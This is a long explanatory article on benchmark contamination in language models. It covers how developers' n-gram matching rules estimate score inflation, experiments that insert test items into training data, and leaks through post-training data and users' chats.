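# Benchmark Contamination Checks by Language-Model Developers, and What Open Reporting Would Require

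## Why a benchmark score depends on what the model was trained on

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of existing text. Developers and researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Each item is a question or task with its correct answer. MMLU, one of the most widely quoted benchmarks, has about 14,000 college-level multiple-choice questions, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add that a data set becomes a benchmark only when a community of researchers adopts it as a shared basis for comparing methods and treats it as representing some wider task or ability. The score is useful mainly as a guide to how the model will do on similar questions, and it is a poor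 guide if the training data included the benchmark's questions and answers.

This problem is usually called benchmark contamination. Developers of large models look for it by searching their training data for test items, and outsiders usually cannot repeat the search.

### The held-out test set

Testing a model on its own training examples shows little more than how well it has memorized them. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *fairness and machine learning*, recount that early pattern recognition researchers often did this because they had so few examples, and that a 1973 textbook already listed "testing on the training data" as a known mistake. The remedy was to train on one part of the data and test on the other. Apart from luck, a model can do well on examples it has not seen only if it has learned something that applies to new cases.

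In the 1980s speech researchers turned this idea into a standing arrangement called the common task framework. As Raji and colleagues describe it, the framework had a public training set, competitors who all tried to learn the same prediction task from it, and a referee who scored their entries. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for much of the early work, when funders had grown wary of AI because it promised more than it delivered. The TIMIT speech recordings, first released on CD-ROM in 1988 under a DARPA programme, were already divided into fixed training and test sets.

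Statisticians advised keeping the test data locked away until the end of the work. Moritz Hardt notes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that practitioners put it on the internet instead, and that for a long time this did surprisingly little harm. Barocas and colleagues point to an experiment in which Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks, following the original procedure. Every model scored lower on the new images, but the models that had led on the old test generally led on the new one too. Although anyone could download the test images in those years, the benchmark usually came with its own training set, so people knew what data the competing models had learned from.

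### Who chooses the training data and who chooses the test

The designer of a benchmark used to specify both the training set and the test set. Language models split these roles, according to Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*. The developer of a model now assembles the training data and often withholds it, while other people write the test items and often publish them. *Training data* here means everything a model learned from, in both pretraining and post-training. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, and most of its text comes from the web. Post-training covers the later stages, in which developers fine-tune the model on examples and apply reinforcement learning. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) still defines a testing dataset as one "distinct from the training data", but for most current models, readers of a benchmark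 score have to take that on trust.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its model Claude Opus 5, shows how much one developer discloses. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). The listed sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and data sets from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where people share code and data. They also include pages collected by Anthropic's own web crawler until July 2026, licensed and private data sets, machine-generated text, and chats from users who allow such use. Benchmark authors commonly publish on GitHub and Hugging Face, so a reader can guess that Anthropic could have collected some test files, but the summary doesn't show whether a particular item ended up in the training data.

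Test material gets into training data by three routes, according to Zhang and colleagues. Web crawlers collect published test sets. Benchmark authors also write items from text that was already public. For example, SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, takes its passages from Wikipedia, so a developer who trains on Wikipedia also trains on the passages used even in SQuAD's withheld items. Finally, people who test a model through the developer's online service send the developer the test items, which it may store and use to train later models.

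It is hard to establish from outside how much each route contributes, but there is some evidence for one public corpus. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues searched C4, a large collection of cleaned web text, for exact matches with benchmark material. For summarisation and similar tasks, between 2% and 25% of the reference answers appeared in C4. They found no case in which an uploaded copy of a benchmark had added both questions and their answers to C4, which suggests that text already on the web was the larger source at that time. C4 predates most of the benchmarks now in use, and this finding may not hold for later crawls.

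Benchmark authors can, with little effort, help keep crawled test files out of training data by adding a canary string, which is a unique run of characters. Developers can then search their training data for the string and drop every document that contains it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, has a canary string in each task. Other benchmarks have since adopted the practice. The string can also help show what a model was trained on, because a model that reproduces it has almost certainly trained on some document that contained it.

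Filtering on canary strings depends on everyone's cooperation, and Zhang and colleagues list several ways it fails. Many benchmarks have no canary, people who copy test items can leave it out, and the Wikipedia article an item is based on never had one. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards), Anthropic reports that it filtered on canary strings and on matching text. It still found rephrased questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in the training data, along with official solutions and answers that other models had generated. The company asked benchmark authors to attach canaries to their benchmarks and benchmark users to attach them to model responses.

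Developers also disagree about whether canaries are worth filtering on. According to the forum post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, both Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro can reproduce the BIG-bench string, and Google does not filter on canaries at all. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google instead searches for the text of the questions, which catches copies with or without the string. That is a reasonable defense, though the commenter would have preferred to filter on canaries as well. A model that reproduces a canary has not necessarily trained on test items, since people also quote the string in discussions about benchmarks.

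### Overlap and contamination

Writers often use one word for both overlap and contamination. *Overlap* is test material that also appears in the training data, whether or not it changes the score. *Contamination* is exposure to test items or their answers that can raise a score even if the model lacks the ability being tested. Zhang and colleagues avoid the word "contamination" because overlap is not always a fault. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) counts prior access as contamination only when it lets the model reach the score through something other than the capability the score is supposed to show. Whether access counts therefore depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. For a quiz meant to measure how many facts a model has absorbed, having read the answer key is contamination, but having read the fact in an encyclopedia is not.

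A benchmark can overlap heavily with training data but have little contamination, as QNLI does. Each QNLI item pairs a question with a sentence from Wikipedia, and the model must decide whether the sentence answers the question. Dodge and colleagues found 54% of the sentences in the training corpus C4 but only 2% of the questions. A count based on sentences would mark more than half the benchmark as exposed, although training on C4 could expose a model to very few of the questions.

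Overlap between a benchmark and the pretraining data can have almost no effect on scores. *Lost in Inference* (2024) examined this for benchmarks of natural language inference, which test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The researchers trained two models from scratch, measured how much of each test item occurred in the pretraining data, and compared the score on the full benchmark with the score on the items that had little or no overlap. The scores were virtually the same. The researchers suspect that the matches came from the first sentence of each pair, which the benchmark creators had taken from public data sets and which doesn't reveal the answer on its own.

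In other cases overlap does go with higher scores, but the amount of overlap does not predict the size of the gain. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, found 29% of MMLU items on pages in Common Crawl, yet models did hardly better on those items than on the rest. For HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the share was only 12% but the advantage reached 7%. For C-Eval, which uses Chinese examination questions, the figures were 46% and 14%. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) reports that larger Llama models usually gained more than smaller ones from the same share of exposed items. The percentage of overlapping items is therefore no basis for correcting a score. Comparing exposed items with the rest can also mislead, because the items found on the web may simply be easier.

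### Seeing the question and seeing the answer

Much of this variation depends on what the model saw. In *question-only exposure*, the training data contained the question or its source text without the answer. In *question-and-answer exposure*, it contained both together. Dodge and colleagues introduced the distinction as "input" and "input-and-label" contamination. One of the MMLU items that Li and colleagues discuss asks for the flaw that critics saw in Anderson's ACT theory, a theory of how the mind works. A model trained on a web page with only the question still has to work out the answer, but if the page also says that critics thought the theory untestable, the model only needs to recall that sentence. The wrong options do not matter for this purpose, and Li and colleagues left them out of their search. Of the 4,077 MMLU items they found, 3,399 appeared with the answer.

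Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, measured the difference with a translation experiment, which avoids the concern about easier items. They removed the test sentences that their training text already contained, about a tenth of the total, and trained two clean models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). Then they continued training saved copies of these models with test sentences mixed in. Some copies received the source sentence with its translation, and others received only one of the two.

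Training on the test set's source sentences together with their translations raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a reference, and the smaller model's by up to about 9. The gains were far smaller on a new test set from the following year, so the models had mostly memorized sentences rather than become better at translating. Training on only the source sentences or only the translations made little consistent difference.

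This is strong evidence that question-and-answer exposure is more serious than question-only exposure. However, it comes from one task and from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the effect grew with model size. Question-only exposure may matter more in other settings. Dodge and colleagues warn that it can make results misleading when a test is meant to measure how a model handles a task with few or no examples.

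### What an investigator can see

How well anyone can answer these questions for a particular model depends on their level of access. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the three levels white-box, grey-box and black-box.

An investigator who has the training data can search it for the test items. A match is itself evidence that the model was exposed to an item, and it also shows whether the answer appeared next to the question. The search depends on a rule for what counts as a match, and it can miss paraphrased items.

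An investigator who has a model's weights (its learned parameters), or the probabilities it assigns to words, can test whether the model predicts the wording of a test item suspiciously well. Many developers release the weights but not the training data, so anyone can download and run these "open" models, but nobody outside the company can look up what they were trained on.

Most users of commercial models can see only the model's answers. They can give the model part of a test item and check whether it recites the rest. A long verbatim recitation is good evidence that the model was exposed to the item, but a failure to recite is weak evidence that it wasn't. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, leave open whether a model that fails to recite a benchmark can still have trained on it, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer could fine-tune a model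 not to reveal its training data.

Normally, only the developer has all three levels of access, but even its knowledge is limited. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some companies do not keep precise records of what went into each stage of training, and a developer cannot search for items from a private benchmark it has never received. Developers do have reason to want to know whether a score is inflated. Anthropic notes that contamination makes it hard to compare one generation of its models with the next. But developers also sell these models, and Sainz and colleagues observe that commercial success is closely tied to performance, so developers have a financial interest in high scores.

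## How a developer checks its own training data

Before training a model, developers search their training data for test items to remove, a step called decontamination. After training, many of them search again to estimate how much the remaining items have raised the model's score. An *internal check* is the contamination analysis that a developer runs on its own model and data. The developer usually does this second search, sorts the test items into those that appear in the training data and those that do not, and compares the model's scores on the two groups.

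The sorting depends on a *matching rule*, the criterion for counting a test item as present in the training data. Developers have used quite different rules, so the same answers from the same model can lead to different estimates.

### From a test item to an estimate of inflation

Copies of a question on the web rarely match the original exactly, because websites change capital letters, punctuation and spacing. The developer therefore begins by normalising both texts to remove these differences. For GPT-3, OpenAI put all words in lower case and dropped the punctuation (Brown, Mann and colleagues, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). For GPT-4, it removed everything except letters and digits (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). Normalising can also create false matches. One of GPT-3's tests asked the model to remove stray symbols from inside a word. Normalising removed those symbols,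 so the check matched many of the test items to ordinary text.

Next, the developer cuts each item into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The runs overlap, with the first starting at word one and the second at word two, so an item of 20 words contains 13 runs of eight words. The developer then searches the training data for every run. This takes much less computing than training does. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) reports that a search of the models' entire training set took about seven hours on an estimated 1,500 processor cores. Pretraining the models took 3.3 million hours of time on GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training.

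The result of the search for one item is its *overlap ratio*:

overlap ratio = the item's n-grams found in the training data ÷ all of the item's n-grams

*Infini-gram mini* (2025), a paper on searching very large text collections, uses the same formula with runs of 50 characters in place of words. OpenAI calculated a similar measure for GPT-2 in 2019. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as the percentage of a whole test set's 8-grams that also occurred in the training text.

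The developer compares the ratio with a threshold to label the item *clean* or *flagged*. Suppose the training data contains 9 of the 13 runs in the 20-word item, a ratio of 69%. If the threshold is 70%, the item is clean. One more matching run would raise the ratio to 77%, and the item would be flagged.

The last step is to score the two groups separately. If exposure to the flagged items helped the model, the clean items show roughly what it would have scored without that help. The usual estimate of inflation is therefore:

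estimated inflation = score on all items − score on clean items

The estimated inflation is the overall score minus the clean score, which equals the share of items flagged multiplied by the gap between the flagged and clean scores. Even a wide gap therefore has little effect on the overall score when few items are flagged. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, the rule flagged 526 of 1,838 items. GPT-3 got 89.9% of the flagged items right, 79.3% of the clean ones and 82.3% overall, so the estimated inflation was 3 points.

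### The rules developers have used

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI had meant to remove all overlap between GPT-3's training data and the benchmarks before training, but a bug left much of it in place. Retraining would have cost too much, so they measured what remained. They flagged a benchmark item if any n-gram from it appeared in the training data, with n ranging from 8 words for benchmarks with short items to 13 for those with long ones. They deliberately made this rule too broad so they could be confident that the unflagged items were clean. They also searched all the text they had collected, although the model trained on only 40% of the filtered Common Crawl documents, so some flags may come from text GPT-3 never saw. For a quarter of the benchmarks, the rule flagged more than half of the items.

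Google's 2022 rule for PaLM required much more overlap. According to *Llama 2*, the rule counted an item as contaminated if at least 70% of the item's 8-grams appeared in the training data. A short quotation inside a long question was no longer enough to flag the question, but a developer using this rule can miss an item when only its decisive part has leaked.

For GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI picked three random runs of 50 characters from each test item and flagged the item if any of them occurred in the pretraining data. Sampling reduces the computation needed but leaves the result partly to chance. If half of an item's possible 50-character runs are in the training data, all three picks will miss them about one time in eight, and if only a tenth are, about three times in four. OpenAI also searched only for the question and its context, leaving out the answer and sometimes the answer options,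 so a match could not show whether the model had seen the answer. The company acknowledged that the method could produce false alarms and misses.

Meta's 2023 rule for Llama 2 measures how much of each benchmark item also appears in the training data. A token counts as contaminated if it belongs to a run of more than 10 tokens that the item and the training data share. To catch matches despite formatting changes, the rule allows the two copies to differ in up to four places, but not within the first 10 tokens. An item's overlap is the percentage of its tokens that are contaminated. Meta called items with less than 20% overlap "clean" and those with 80% or more "dirty".

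Meta then compared the model's scores on four overlapping groups of items: clean, not clean, dirty and not dirty. If contamination had helped the model, it should score below average on the clean and not-dirty items and above average on the dirty and not-clean items. Meta counted a benchmark as affected only if the scores for all four groups differed from the average by more than about two standard errors. It also repeated the analysis with minimum match lengths from 10 to 50 tokens, because an item can look heavily exposed when its matches are fragments from many unrelated documents.

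In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta again used n-grams. It estimated that overlap might have added up to 8 points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024). Researchers in 2025 mostly combined elements of earlier methods. *Infini-gram mini* combines GPT-4's 50-character sequences with Llama 2's cut-offs of 20% and 80%, but checks every sequence that starts at a new word instead of sampling three. For their translation experiment, Kocyigit and colleagues searched for 8-token sequences without normalising the text. They flagged an example if its longest match covered more than 70% of the source sentence or of the translation.

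A hypothetical test question shows how much the rules' results can differ. It has 40 words, including a 15-word sentence quoted from a well-known speech, and the rest is new. Its words average five letters, and each word is one token.

| Rule | What the search finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: any shared run of 13 words | 3 runs | Flagged |
| PaLM: at least 70% of 8-word runs | 8 of 33 runs, or 24% | Not flagged |
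| GPT-4: any of three random 50-character runs | 26 of 151 possible runs match | Flagged about 43% of the time |
| Llama 2: percentage of tokens in shared runs | 15 of 40 tokens, or 38% | Neither clean nor dirty |

PaLM's rule handles this item best if the quotation reveals nothing about the answer. But the rule would wrongly call the item clean if the 15 words the model had seen were the question and its answer, and the other 25 were standard instructions.

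### One set of answers, two estimates

Such disagreements affect the estimate of how much contamination inflated the score. Suppose a model answers 720 of 1,000 items correctly, a score of 72%. Rule A flags 100 items as contaminated. The model answers 630 of the remaining 900 correctly, or 70%, so the estimated inflation is 2 points. Rule B flags 400 items. The model answers 408 of the remaining 600 correctly, or 68%, so the estimated inflation is 4 points.

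Both calculations are correct. The gap between flagged and clean items is smaller under rule B (10 points against 20), but it applies to four times as many items. If a developer reports "2 points of inflation" without stating its rule, readers cannot interpret the number or compare it with another developer's 4 points.

Meta's published results for Llama 2 show that the estimated inflation depends on the overlap cut-off. The largest model scored 82.5% on HellaSwag. Excluding every item with at least 20% overlap with the training data lowers the score to 80.0%, an inflation of 2.5 points. Excluding only items with at least 80% overlap lowers it to 81.6%, an inflation of 0.9 points. On MMLU, the lower cut-off gives the smaller estimate, 0.9 points compared with 1.2 at the higher one.

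The rules also differ in how much training text they mark. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) applied them in the other direction, to find training text that overlaps with a benchmark. For one data set of CNN news, a PaLM-style rule with 8-grams and a 70% threshold marked 0.03% of the training data, while a Llama 2-style rule with runs of 14 tokens and the same threshold marked 14.71%. Such differences help explain why Zhang and colleagues call developers' methods "inconsistent, opaque, and often not comprehensive".

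### Common phrases and quotations

A rule produces a false positive when it flags an item that the training data does not give away. Many false positives come from phrases that are common on the web. Brown and colleagues found that the 13-word runs occurring in more than ten training documents were mostly well-known cultural phrases, legal boilerplate and similar text. They left these runs in the training data because they wanted the model to learn them. Mathematical word problems also produce false positives, because they reuse stock wording. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* gives the example of a problem that matched on "a mosaic with chips of", a phrase that does not help solve it.

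Quotations cause false positives too. Brown and colleagues first deleted any training document that shared a single 13-word run with a test. This could remove a whole book because a Wikipedia article in some test set quoted a line from it. They then cut out only the shared run and 200 characters around it.

GPT-3's contamination rule flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension tests, QuAC, SQuAD 2 and DROP. In every match that Brown and colleagues checked by hand, the training data contained the passage but not the questions or answers. The tests supply the passage anyway, so training on it helps a model little.

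The size of the training data also affects the results, because a larger collection of text contains more accidental matches. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Google's paper on its FLAN model, applied GPT-3's rule to a corpus almost five times as large and warned that this might have caused more items to be wrongly flagged. Figures from two developers who use the same rule may therefore not be quite comparable.

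If a rule misses items that the model has seen, they stay in the clean group and raise its score, so the estimated inflation comes out too low. Wrongly flagging ordinary items at random should leave the clean score about the same, but based on fewer items. In QuAC, only 38 of 7,353 items remained clean. GPT-3 scored about 10 points higher on those 38 than on the flagged items, but with so few clean items, the difference is very weak evidence about contamination.

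### Why the gap is not the effect of contamination

Even if a rule flagged every leaked item and nothing else, the estimate would still assume that flagged and clean items are equally hard. People don't choose at random which questions to copy and post online, so the ones they post may be harder or easier than the rest.

GPT-3 scored about 11 points higher on flagged PIQA items than on clean ones. Memorisation could explain the gap, but Brown and colleagues found a similar drop on the clean items in a model 25 times smaller, which had far less capacity to memorise. They concluded that the flagged items were probably easier. Some of PIQA's material came from web pages, and questions written this way may be more straightforward. Brown and colleagues could not prove this explanation, and they marked the PIQA score with an asterisk.

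The gap was far wider in one of GPT-3's anagram tests, where the model scored 76% on flagged items and 37% on clean ones. The flagged items were mostly palindromes, such as "kayak", and other trivial cases. Removing them lowered the score because the remaining items were harder, not because the model had memorized the flagged ones.

Comparing scores on flagged and clean questions can also understate how much contamination helped, if the flagged questions are harder. OpenAI's check flagged 39 of the 100 multiple-choice questions that it gave GPT-4 from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. GPT-4 answered 25 of those 39 correctly (64%), compared with 51 of the 61 clean ones (84%). Seeing a question in training probably didn't make GPT-4 worse at it. More likely, the flagged questions were harder, in which case exposure could have helped the model considerably without the comparison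 showing it. On the multiple-choice part of an English literature exam, GPT-4 scored 76% on flagged questions and 60% on clean ones, but only 10 questions were clean. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* concludes that contamination had "very little effect on the reported results". The table supports this in the sense that scores changed little when OpenAI left out the flagged questions, but it is much weaker evidence that exposure did not help.

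Brown and colleagues recognised that, in their own analysis, memorised items might inflate a score while the clean items happened to be easier, so that the two errors cancelled out. They thought this unlikely because the difference was close to zero on so many benchmarks and small models showed the same pattern. Their argument is reasonable for the benchmarks as a group, but it can't rule out that the errors cancelled on any particular one.

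Comparing a large model with a small one, as was done for PIQA, is an easy way to improve on measuring a single model's score gap between flagged and unflagged items. If the gap is the same for both models, it is more likely to come from a difference in difficulty than from memorisation. The comparison is imperfect because small models also memorise to some extent, and the difference in difficulty may itself change with a model's ability.

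### Judging the rules by their effect on scores

It is hard to say which rule is best without an independent list of the items a model benefited from. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* proposes judging a rule by whether it picks out items on which the model has a measurable advantage. The study compared four rules on 13 benchmarks and seven models without post-training. Four were from Meta's first Llama series, with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The other three were Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, trained on a public text collection called the Pile.

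Three of the rules followed those used for GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 2, though the researchers varied the settings. They devised the fourth, called longest-match, which counts only the longest stretch of text that an item shares with the training data, so scattered fragments from different documents cannot add up to a high ratio. For each pair of model and benchmark, the researchers tried a range of thresholds and chose the one at which the estimated inflation was largest relative to its statistical error.

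Longest-match detected statistically significant score inflation in 54 combinations of model and benchmark, while each of the other rules detected it in 33 to 37. Only longest-match detected any on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH and the programming benchmark MBPP. The best thresholds were usually far below PaLM's 70%. For MMLU the best threshold was about 8%, so a matching stretch covering about a twelfth of an item was enough to be associated with a higher score.

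Shorter runs also worked better. On PIQA, 68% of the items shared at least one 8-token run with the Llama training data, but only 34% shared a 10-token run. The model had an advantage on many of the items that the longer runs missed. Ignoring text that appeared only once in the training data made the rules worse. Llama 2's tolerance for small gaps made almost no difference, because it raised the overlap of nearly all items and barely changed their order.

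With the best settings, the estimates were much higher than those in most developers' reports. For the largest Llama model, the estimated inflation was 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 points on HumanEval, a programming test. It was 10 points or more on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. For the smaller Pythia models, the estimates were about 2 to 8 points. The researchers conclude that developers have often underestimated contamination because their rules missed too many items or flagged too many irrelevant ones.

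That conclusion is probably right about the rules, but the effect sizes call for caution because a method that looks for the setting with the strongest effect tends to overstate it. The method may also favor a rule that picks out easy items. The researchers acknowledge this second risk but doubt that such a rule would do well across many benchmarks. They also note that their analysis is correlational and of little use when nearly all of a benchmark is flagged. On the Llama data, 8 of the 13 benchmarks had more than half of their items flagged as contaminated.

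The study also found heavy overlap with no measurable benefit. On COPA and SIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, the rules flagged up to about half of the items, but no model scored measurably better on them. At the most lenient settings, the rules flagged up to about 90% of some mathematics and programming benchmarks in the Pile, again with no measurable gain for the Pythia models. The matches may have been meaningless, or the models may have been too weak to use them, and we can't determine which by comparing scores.

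### Adding test items on purpose

Researchers can avoid these problems by running an experiment. They add a randomly chosen set of test items to the training data, hold back the rest, and compare the model's scores on the two sets. Because the split is random, a systematic difference in difficulty can't explain a gap in scores.

Bordt and colleagues trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on data that included benchmark questions. They first removed near-duplicates from seven benchmarks, because every benchmark contained questions that were almost the same as others or gave away their answers. They then mixed the remaining questions, kept 10,000 out of the training data, and inserted others 4 to 144 times each at random positions. A model with 774 million parameters scored 49% on the questions it had never seen, 65% on those inserted four times and 81% on those inserted twelve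 times.

These models had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget under the "Chinchilla" scaling law. Developers now usually train on far more text. When the smallest model trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, it did 18 points better on questions inserted twelve times than on unseen ones, but at fifteen times the amount, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

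The explanation is that the model forgets the questions as training continues. Bordt and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they inserted the questions only during an early part of training. After enough further training on other text, even questions that the model had seen 144 times no longer gave an advantage. They then added benchmark questions four times to the training of a partly trained copy of OLMo-7B, a larger open model with 7 billion parameters, and its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After they continued normal training for 13% of the remaining time, 87% of the gain disappeared, leaving about 2 points.

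This is the best evidence for developers who say that a few leaked test items do little harm. Llama 3 70B was reportedly trained on more than ten times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, and Bordt and colleagues think that many recent models have forgotten the data from the start of their training.

The translation experiments by Kocyigit and colleagues suggest that this is only partly reassuring. Besides varying whether the model saw the translation, they varied when it saw the test sentences and how many copies it saw (1, 10 or 100), testing 42 conditions for each of two model sizes. A concentrated burst of test sentences raised the score sharply, but the gain then faded. With 100 copies in German-to-English translation, for example, a gain of about 70 BLEU points shrank to about 40 after some 100,000 further training steps. Later bursts caused smaller jumps but left a larger advantage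 at the end.

Spreading the copies evenly through training had the most lasting effect. Bordt and colleagues also found that their models retained questions best when these recurred throughout training, even better than questions seen near the end. Developers commonly shuffle their pretraining data, which would scatter copies of a popular benchmark through it in much the same way. Forgetting therefore offers the most protection against items that appear only early in training, and the least against items that recur throughout.

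The amount of training text does not fully explain the difference between the two studies. Kocyigit and colleagues trained both models on 325 billion tokens. This is about twice the Chinchilla amount for the 8-billion-parameter model, where forgetting should be limited, but about sixteen times the amount for the 1-billion-parameter model. The smaller model still gained up to 9 BLEU points in the worst conditions. Translation may behave differently from multiple-choice questions, perhaps because a partly memorized reference translation still earns some credit.

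In preliminary tests for their insertion experiments, Bordt and colleagues found that inserting a question once often changed accuracy by only one or two points, too little for them to measure reliably. This is also in some tension with *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, which compared flagging rules and found that even text with a single match in the training data was worth flagging. One possible explanation is that an exact match is a sign of other, slightly reworded copies that the rule misses. Another is that questions with a match are easier, which a comparison without an experiment cannot rule out.

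Developers can run insertion tests on their own models, and Google has done so in a simple form. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* reports that Google fine-tuned its Gemini models on websites containing extracts from HellaSwag, and lists the impact as 4.9 points for Gemini Pro and 8.2 for Gemini Ultra. For Gemini 1.5, fine-tuning on reformatted copies of HumanEval had an impact of 14.6 points. Fine-tuning takes much less compute than a new pretraining run, but the model sees the benchmark items at the very end of training, so no later training can weaken their effect. The figures therefore show how much the models could gain from such material, and probably overstate what they gained from stray copies in pretraining.

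Kocyigit and colleagues continued the pretraining of saved copies, which comes closer to real conditions and took less than half the computing of training every model from scratch. A developer could do the same with a smaller version of its main model to measure how much leaked items raise scores on a benchmark. The search of the training data would show how many of the benchmark's items had leaked. The developer would need both results to estimate how much leaks inflated a published score.

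*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) studied semantic duplicates, which have the same or nearly the same content as a test item but different wording. Training on them raised benchmark scores by up to 22 points in controlled experiments, and n-gram filters do not detect them.

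## Leaks that a search of pretraining data misses

A developer can search all of its pretraining data with a good matching rule and still miss answers that reached the model. The answers may be in the post-training data, they may be paraphrased, or the model may encounter them only during the test. Angulo and colleagues sort these leaks into five types by what reaches the model, and pair each type with the remedies that work against it.

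| Type | What reaches the model | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any wording or language | Keep the item private, or remove it from the training data |
| Derivative | The document that the item was written from | Track the sources of items, and write items that draw on several sources |
| Temporal | The outcome the item asks about, published later | Use questions that were still open when the training data ends |
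| Distributional | Many examples of the same pattern | Change names and numbers, or generate new items, and compare scores |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Isolate the model and review its transcripts |

A test item that leaks through fine-tuning data, a user's chat or a translation still counts as direct contamination, because its authors could have prevented the leak by keeping the item private. On this account, a private test set protects only against direct contamination. The types are sometimes hard to apply. Two outside coders who used the scheme on 29 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports often disagreed about whether acquired contamination was possible in the evaluation.

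### Post-training data and text from other models

Post-training data sets are much smaller than pretraining data, but many of their examples are questions with worked answers, like test items. The model is also trained on these examples late, so little further training follows that could make it forget them. A search of the pretraining data, such as the one OpenAI described for GPT-4, cannot find test items in the post-training data.

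Olmo 3, an open model with public training data, had a leak of this kind. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* found that the model's reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had filtered its data for test items and reported a ZebraLogic score. That score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, probably because of the copies, according to the paper. The team has since fixed the error. N-gram rules are good at catching exact copies, so a thorough text search of the reinforcement-learning data should have found these.

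Public data sets for post-training often contain test items too. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open post-training methods, lists several that overlap with common benchmarks. One of them, NuminaMath-TIR, overlapped with 18.2% of the test items in MATH, a set of competition problems. A developer that adds such a data set without searching it also adds the test items to its training data.

Text written by other models is harder to check, because a model seldom repeats a test item word for word. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) examined CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming examples that an OpenAI model generated, and found reworded versions of 21 of the 164 items in HumanEval, or 12.8%. One item asks for a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n, and CodeAlpaca has the same task under a different function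 name. The match would look the same whether the OpenAI model learned the task from HumanEval or just produced a common beginner's exercise.

Post-training can also bring back the effect of a leak that pretraining seemed to have erased. The experiments on forgetting described above tested models that had only been pretrained. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four small models on 25 billion tokens, with and without a leak. The leak was five copies of the test items from GSM8K (mathematics) and MBPP (programming), placed within the first 2 billion tokens. By the end of this training, the contaminated and clean models scored about the same. After both versions received the same clean post-training, the contaminated models scored 2 to 4 points higher in most cases.

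Fine-tuning on examples widened the contaminated models' lead only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also led, by a smaller margin, on related tests that had not leaked, so some of their gain was probably real skill. The gaps are small, and the error estimates leave out variation between training runs, so the pattern across models is more convincing than any single figure. If the pattern holds for larger models, a developer that measures a leak's effect right after pretraining will underestimate it and should measure again on the finished model.

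Reinforcement learning can also hide a leak. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on contaminated data, which raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks from 21% to 29%. Reinforcement learning then raised the average to 32% and weakened the signs of contamination that outsiders can test for. The developer can still search the fine-tuning data, so its internal check is more important for this kind of leak.

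### Test items that users send to a model

Some developers train on conversations with users, including researchers running benchmarks. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) tried to count how many test items had reached OpenAI this way. They reviewed 212 relevant papers on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from the first year of ChatGPT and found 90 in which researchers had used the ChatGPT website. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on conversations from the website, though not on data sent through its programming interface, and the review found no sign that any of these researchers had opted out. Together, they had sent about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks.

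This is the number of samples OpenAI could have trained on, and nobody outside the company knows how many it used. Few are known to be test items, since nearly 94% came from data sets that the papers did not divide into training and test portions. Only 5.6%, or roughly 260,000, came from portions labeled as test or development sets. The total could be too high, because the researchers assumed that a paper's authors had sent the whole data set if the paper did not mention sampling. It could also be too low, because when several papers used the same data set, the researchers counted only the largest share.

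*Tulu 3* provides more direct evidence that chat logs contain test items. It reports that LMSys Chat, a public collection of real conversations with language models, overlapped with 10.3% of MMLU items. It also warns that such logs are likely to contain benchmark material and that developers should filter them before training.

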